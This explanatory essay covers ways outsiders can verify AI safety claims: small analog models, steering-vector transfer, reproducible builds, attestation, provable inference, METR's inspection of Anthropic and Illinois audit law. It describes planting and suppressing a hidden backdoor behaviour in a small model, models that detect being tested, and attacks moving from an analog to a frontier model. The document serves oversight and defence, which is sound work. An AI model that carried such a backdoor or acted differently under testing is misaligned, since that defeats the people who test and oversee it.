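Published safety code is of limited use to researchers who have no similar model to run it on. To address this, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" model, trained on the same data with the same objectives and then taught to imitate the large one. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters. The company would publish it one to three months after the large model, under a permissive licence, with the training scripts or equivalent documentation and a general description of the data.

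OpenAI has already done something similar for a classifier by publicly releasing gpt-oss-safeguard, which is related to its internal Safety Reasoner. The proposal would extend this to the main model.

It depends on whether safety methods developed on a small model also work on a large one. The best evidence involves steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a study that shares an author with their proposal. In it, researchers planted a hidden bad behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. They then translated the vector for use in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the rate of the bad behaviour from about 100% to under 5%. That was within two percentage points of the rate with vectors made for those models.

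Another group translated vectors with a simple linear map. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the small and large models' internal representations of the same token $i$, the method finds the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert M a_i - b_i \rVert^2$$

over 100,000 tokens, and then uses $Mv$ in the large model in place of the vector $v$ from the small one. Vectors from Llama models with one and three billion parameters worked in an eight-billion-parameter model about as well as its own. Each of the two studies used less than $80 of computing.

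These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in size was eightfold, from one billion parameters to eight. Under the proposed limits, a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. For instance, a small model might never detect that it is being tested, so researchers could not use it to study models that do. Finding $M$ also requires the large model's internal numbers, so the developer would have to make the translation itself and report whether it worked.

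The proposal estimates the cost of an eight-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model. That looks too low if the analog really has to learn from the same data. Suppose the data come to 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training would take

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations.}$$

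A processor that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need 500,000 hours, compared with the 5,700 in the proposal. At the proposal's price of $12.29 an hour, that would cost about $6.1 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could still afford it, and could spend less by using only part of the data.

Upadhyay and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, which more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies have used, as evidence that companies can do this without losing business. But Llama was Meta's main line of models, not a small copy of a closed one. Its popularity shows that researchers want open weights, but it is little evidence of how well a small copy would represent a closed model.

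An analog could also help attackers. If the two models are similar enough for a safety method to transfer, some attacks will probably transfer too, and attackers could develop them on the small model without risking the loss of an account. The proposal would require a security evaluation before release. That evaluation should include attacking the analog and testing whether each successful attack also works on the large model, which the developer can still correct because it kept the weights.

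## How could outsiders tell that the published code is the code in use?

Anyone can read Chromium's source, but that does not show what went into the copy of Chrome that people download. Google compiles Chrome on its own machines and includes parts it does not publish. Published AI material can leave the same doubt, as when xAI's published prompts for Grok omitted a line that was in use.

### The voice-search module of 2015

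In 2015 users of Debian, a Linux distribution with strict rules about free software, found that a browser compiled from open code could still download closed code. After they upgraded to Chromium 43, the browser silently downloaded an extension called "Chrome Hotword Shared Module", which listened for the words "OK Google". A user noticed unexpected network traffic and filed a bug report, which Klimov (2015) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list under the heading *chromium: unconditionally downloads binary blob*. According to the report, the module came without source code, there seemed to be no way to refuse it, and the browser left it out of the list of extensions.

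Michael Gilbert (2015), a Debian developer, replied that there had been "an incredible amount of misinformation" about the bug. Because the module ran inside a sandbox, Gilbert thought running it was much like visiting a website that used the same technology, although its automatic access to the microphone deserved criticism. According to a message in Ubuntu's bug tracker, Debian had already disabled the technology the module needed, so it probably could not run there. In the same discussion as Gilbert, Mitterer (2015) disagreed, arguing that nobody could really tell what a program without source code was, and that even rebuilding it from public code would not settle the matter.

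Chromium's developers provided a build setting that left the feature out, as penalvch noted in *Opt-out Chrome Hotword Shared Module*, a request for Ubuntu to use it too. Debian used the setting to compile a browser without the module. Publishing the code therefore helped after the discovery, but it had not prevented the download. A program that fetches more code after installation can also receive different files at different times or on different computers, so any check has to cover those later downloads as well.

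### From source code to a running program

Engineers have three main ways to connect published code to the program in use. All of them rely on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and a good hash makes it practically impossible to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

A reproducible build lets outsiders check that a program was made from the published source. The developer keeps constant everything that might vary during compilation, such as the compiler version, the order of the files, and the dates and folder names that compilers often write into their output. Outsiders then compile the source under the same conditions and compare their result with the shipped program, ignoring the developer's digital signature, which they cannot reproduce. If everything else matches, the developer did not add anything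 to the program that is missing from the source. If it doesn't match, someone has to find out whether the difference is a harmless one, such as a date, or a backdoor. Outsiders cannot do this for Chrome because they lack Google's internal files.

Even with reproducible builds, a developer could send a special version to one person. A transparency log makes that hard to do quietly. The developer enters the fingerprint of each release in a public list that it can extend but not alter unnoticed, and users' software rejects any release that is not on the list. The log combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. For four releases with fingerprints $h_1$ to $h_4$, the final value is

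$$r = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values together. Changing any old entry changes $r$. Proving that a release is in the log takes only about $\log_2 n$ fingerprints for $n$ entries, or 20 for a million. But outsiders have to compare the values of $r$ they receive, since the developer could otherwise show one log to a target and another to everyone else. The log also accepts a harmful release as readily as a good one. Its benefit is that investigators can find the release afterwards.

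Attestation lets users check what software is running on a server they cannot examine. As the server starts, its hardware takes the fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. A chip with a secret key signs the fingerprints, together with a random number that the user's device has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and looks for the fingerprints in the log. If both checks pass, it sends its data, encrypted so that only that server can read it. Users still have to trust the chip maker and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

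### How Apple does it

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's server system for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the servers to use personal data only to answer the request, to keep none of it afterwards, and to prevent even Apple's staff from seeing it. Apple wanted technical measures to enforce these requirements, so that users would not have to rely on its word.

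In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, Apple promised to publish the software image of every version it deploys and record each one in an append-only log. The check on the user's device follows the steps above. According to Apple's text as copied on ComputerBase, a German technology site, the device gives the key to a request only to servers whose attested fingerprints match a release in the log. Apple adds that the servers refuse to load unauthorised software, so the attestation covers all the code on them. If Apple installed an unlisted version, users' devices should therefore stop sending requests to the servers running it.

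Apple publishes far less source code than compiled software. SecurityWeek names four components:

- CloudAttestation, which checks that the servers' attestations are valid
- Thimble, which enforces the log check on the user's device
- splunkloggingd, which filters server logs so that they do not reveal personal data
- srd_tools, which runs Apple's research environment

AppleInsider reports that the licence allows analysis only. The contents list of Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas captured in 2026, still listed source code only for "certain security-critical PCC components". For the rest, researchers can run the compiled releases on a Mac in a simulation of the server. Apple also pays for reports of flaws.

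Nobody outside Apple can rebuild all of Private Cloud Compute from source and compare the result with what the servers run. Researchers can confirm that the servers run the software Apple provides for study, but they have to study most of it in compiled form, which is slow. Private Cloud Compute is therefore easier to verify than Chrome, though much less open than Chromium. An AI developer could likewise make a closed service verifiable without giving competitors anything to build on.

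### What attestation can establish about an AI service

A developer can also publish the fingerprint of a model's weights file while keeping the weights secret. An attested server could then show that it was running a particular program with that weights file. If the developer included the system prompt and classifiers in the measurement, users could check those too. This check would have exposed the difference between Grok's published prompts and the ones in use.

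A fingerprint identifies a model but doesn't show whether it is safe, so someone still has to test it. Attestation also doesn't rule out other systems running alongside the attested one. The company might serve other customers from ordinary machines, run a stronger model internally, or read messages before they are encrypted.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that smaller companies already sell attested AI services and that OpenAI said in November it was testing one. Attackers broke into two of these services that month. At one company, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the protection worked as designed, but the software inside it had a flaw that let an intruder run code. Outside reviewers had examined every release from this second company since July. In August they noticed that certain controls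 needed no password, but they missed the two further weaknesses that the attacker used.

Miller also describes a flaw in a third service that could have let an insider read its answers. Four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's own, had missed it since March. Only one professional audit had covered any of the shared software behind these services, and Miller knew of no programme that paid people to find flaws in the services. Outsiders can use attestation to identify which code to examine, but they still need people to examine it.

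### Proving which model gave an answer

In November 2026 Anthropic, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, published a prototype called FlashProve that does not depend on trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a small file that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to any reply, showing that the committed model produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

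Similarly, safety testers cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. With a system like this, a tester could publish the commitment with its results, and customers could check their own replies against it.

The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Preparing the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests, took 39 minutes. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was almost 19 megabytes, and checking it took about 20 seconds. The main burden is producing proofs, which took about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

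A provider would not have to prove every reply. Suppose it secretly used a cheaper model for a fraction $f$ of its replies, and a checker later picked $k$ replies at random and asked for proofs. The chance of catching at least one substitution would be

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^k.$$

If 1% of replies came from the cheaper model, 300 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. Proving one reply in every 1,000 would add only about 7% to the computing bill at the lower overhead. The provider must not know beforehand which replies the checker will pick, and its proving program must reproduce the original replies exactly.

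FlashProve also has a small version of the problem it addresses. Its design exists as a paper, a formal protocol with machine-checked proofs, and the running code. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the three agree, so someone has to compare them by hand.

These methods concern the use of a finished model and do not show that the published training code and data produced it. Outsiders could test that by repeating the training, but few could afford to do so for a leading model, and even small differences in the order of calculations could change the result. For a release like Ai2's Olmo 3, which includes copies saved during training, an outsider could repeat only the training between two copies and see whether the result comes close to the later one. That would be much cheaper, but it would leave the rest of the training unchecked.

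### Letting a trusted outsider inspect

Some claims are too broad to check with a fingerprint, such as how quickly a company's models are improving or whether the company follows its own safety rules. The company can instead show its internal records to an outsider who reports publicly on them.

METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

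METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Readers cannot narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

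METR's access had other limits. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

Even so, METR found information that was missing from Anthropic's public documents. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

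In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's willingness to criticise the company that gives it access is a good sign of independence, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to return.

A British parliamentary committee has been trying to see the missing evidence. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same heading, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is strong, because Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that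 publication could help other developers, and a confidential copy would carry much less of that risk.

### Audits required by law

Illinois will require some outside inspection. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

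The law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and requires a summary and a redacted report to be published within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The full audit may therefore contain evidence that the public never sees, as METR's did. The audit tests whether the developer complies with its own safety framework. If that framework contains no promise that a published classifier or prompt is the one in use, the auditor may have no reason to check.

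### What each kind of check costs and covers

| Check | What outsiders can confirm | What they still have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published source and a reproducible build | A program matches its source | Whatever runs on the company's servers | Careful build settings, and people to read the code |
| Log and attestation | A server runs a listed program and weights file | The chip maker, and any system outside the protected server | Special hardware, and a review of each release |
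| Cryptographic proof | A committed model gave a particular reply | The model's behaviour, and the company's handling of data | About 72 times the usual processor time for each proved reply |
| Outside inspector | What the inspector reports about the company's records and conduct | The inspector's judgement, and the company's choice of what to show | Months of expert work |

For agent software that runs on the user's own computer, publishing the code with a reproducible build is the best choice. This takes few resources, and anyone can repeat the check without a company's approval. It achieves much less for a hosted model, because the important parts are on the company's servers.

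An inspector can examine much more of a company, and the inspection need not be expensive. METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, which costs very little compared with a frontier model. But outsiders without the evidence cannot repeat an inspection, and its findings describe the company only at the time of the visit.

Attestation could partly make up for that last weakness. An inspector could test the closed weights and safeguards, then publish their fingerprints with the findings. Customers' software could refuse any server running something else. The company would keep its weights secret, and users would know they were getting the version the inspector had examined. Each new model or classifier would need another inspection, and Anthropic alone changed Fable 5's classifiers at least twice in the summer of 2026.
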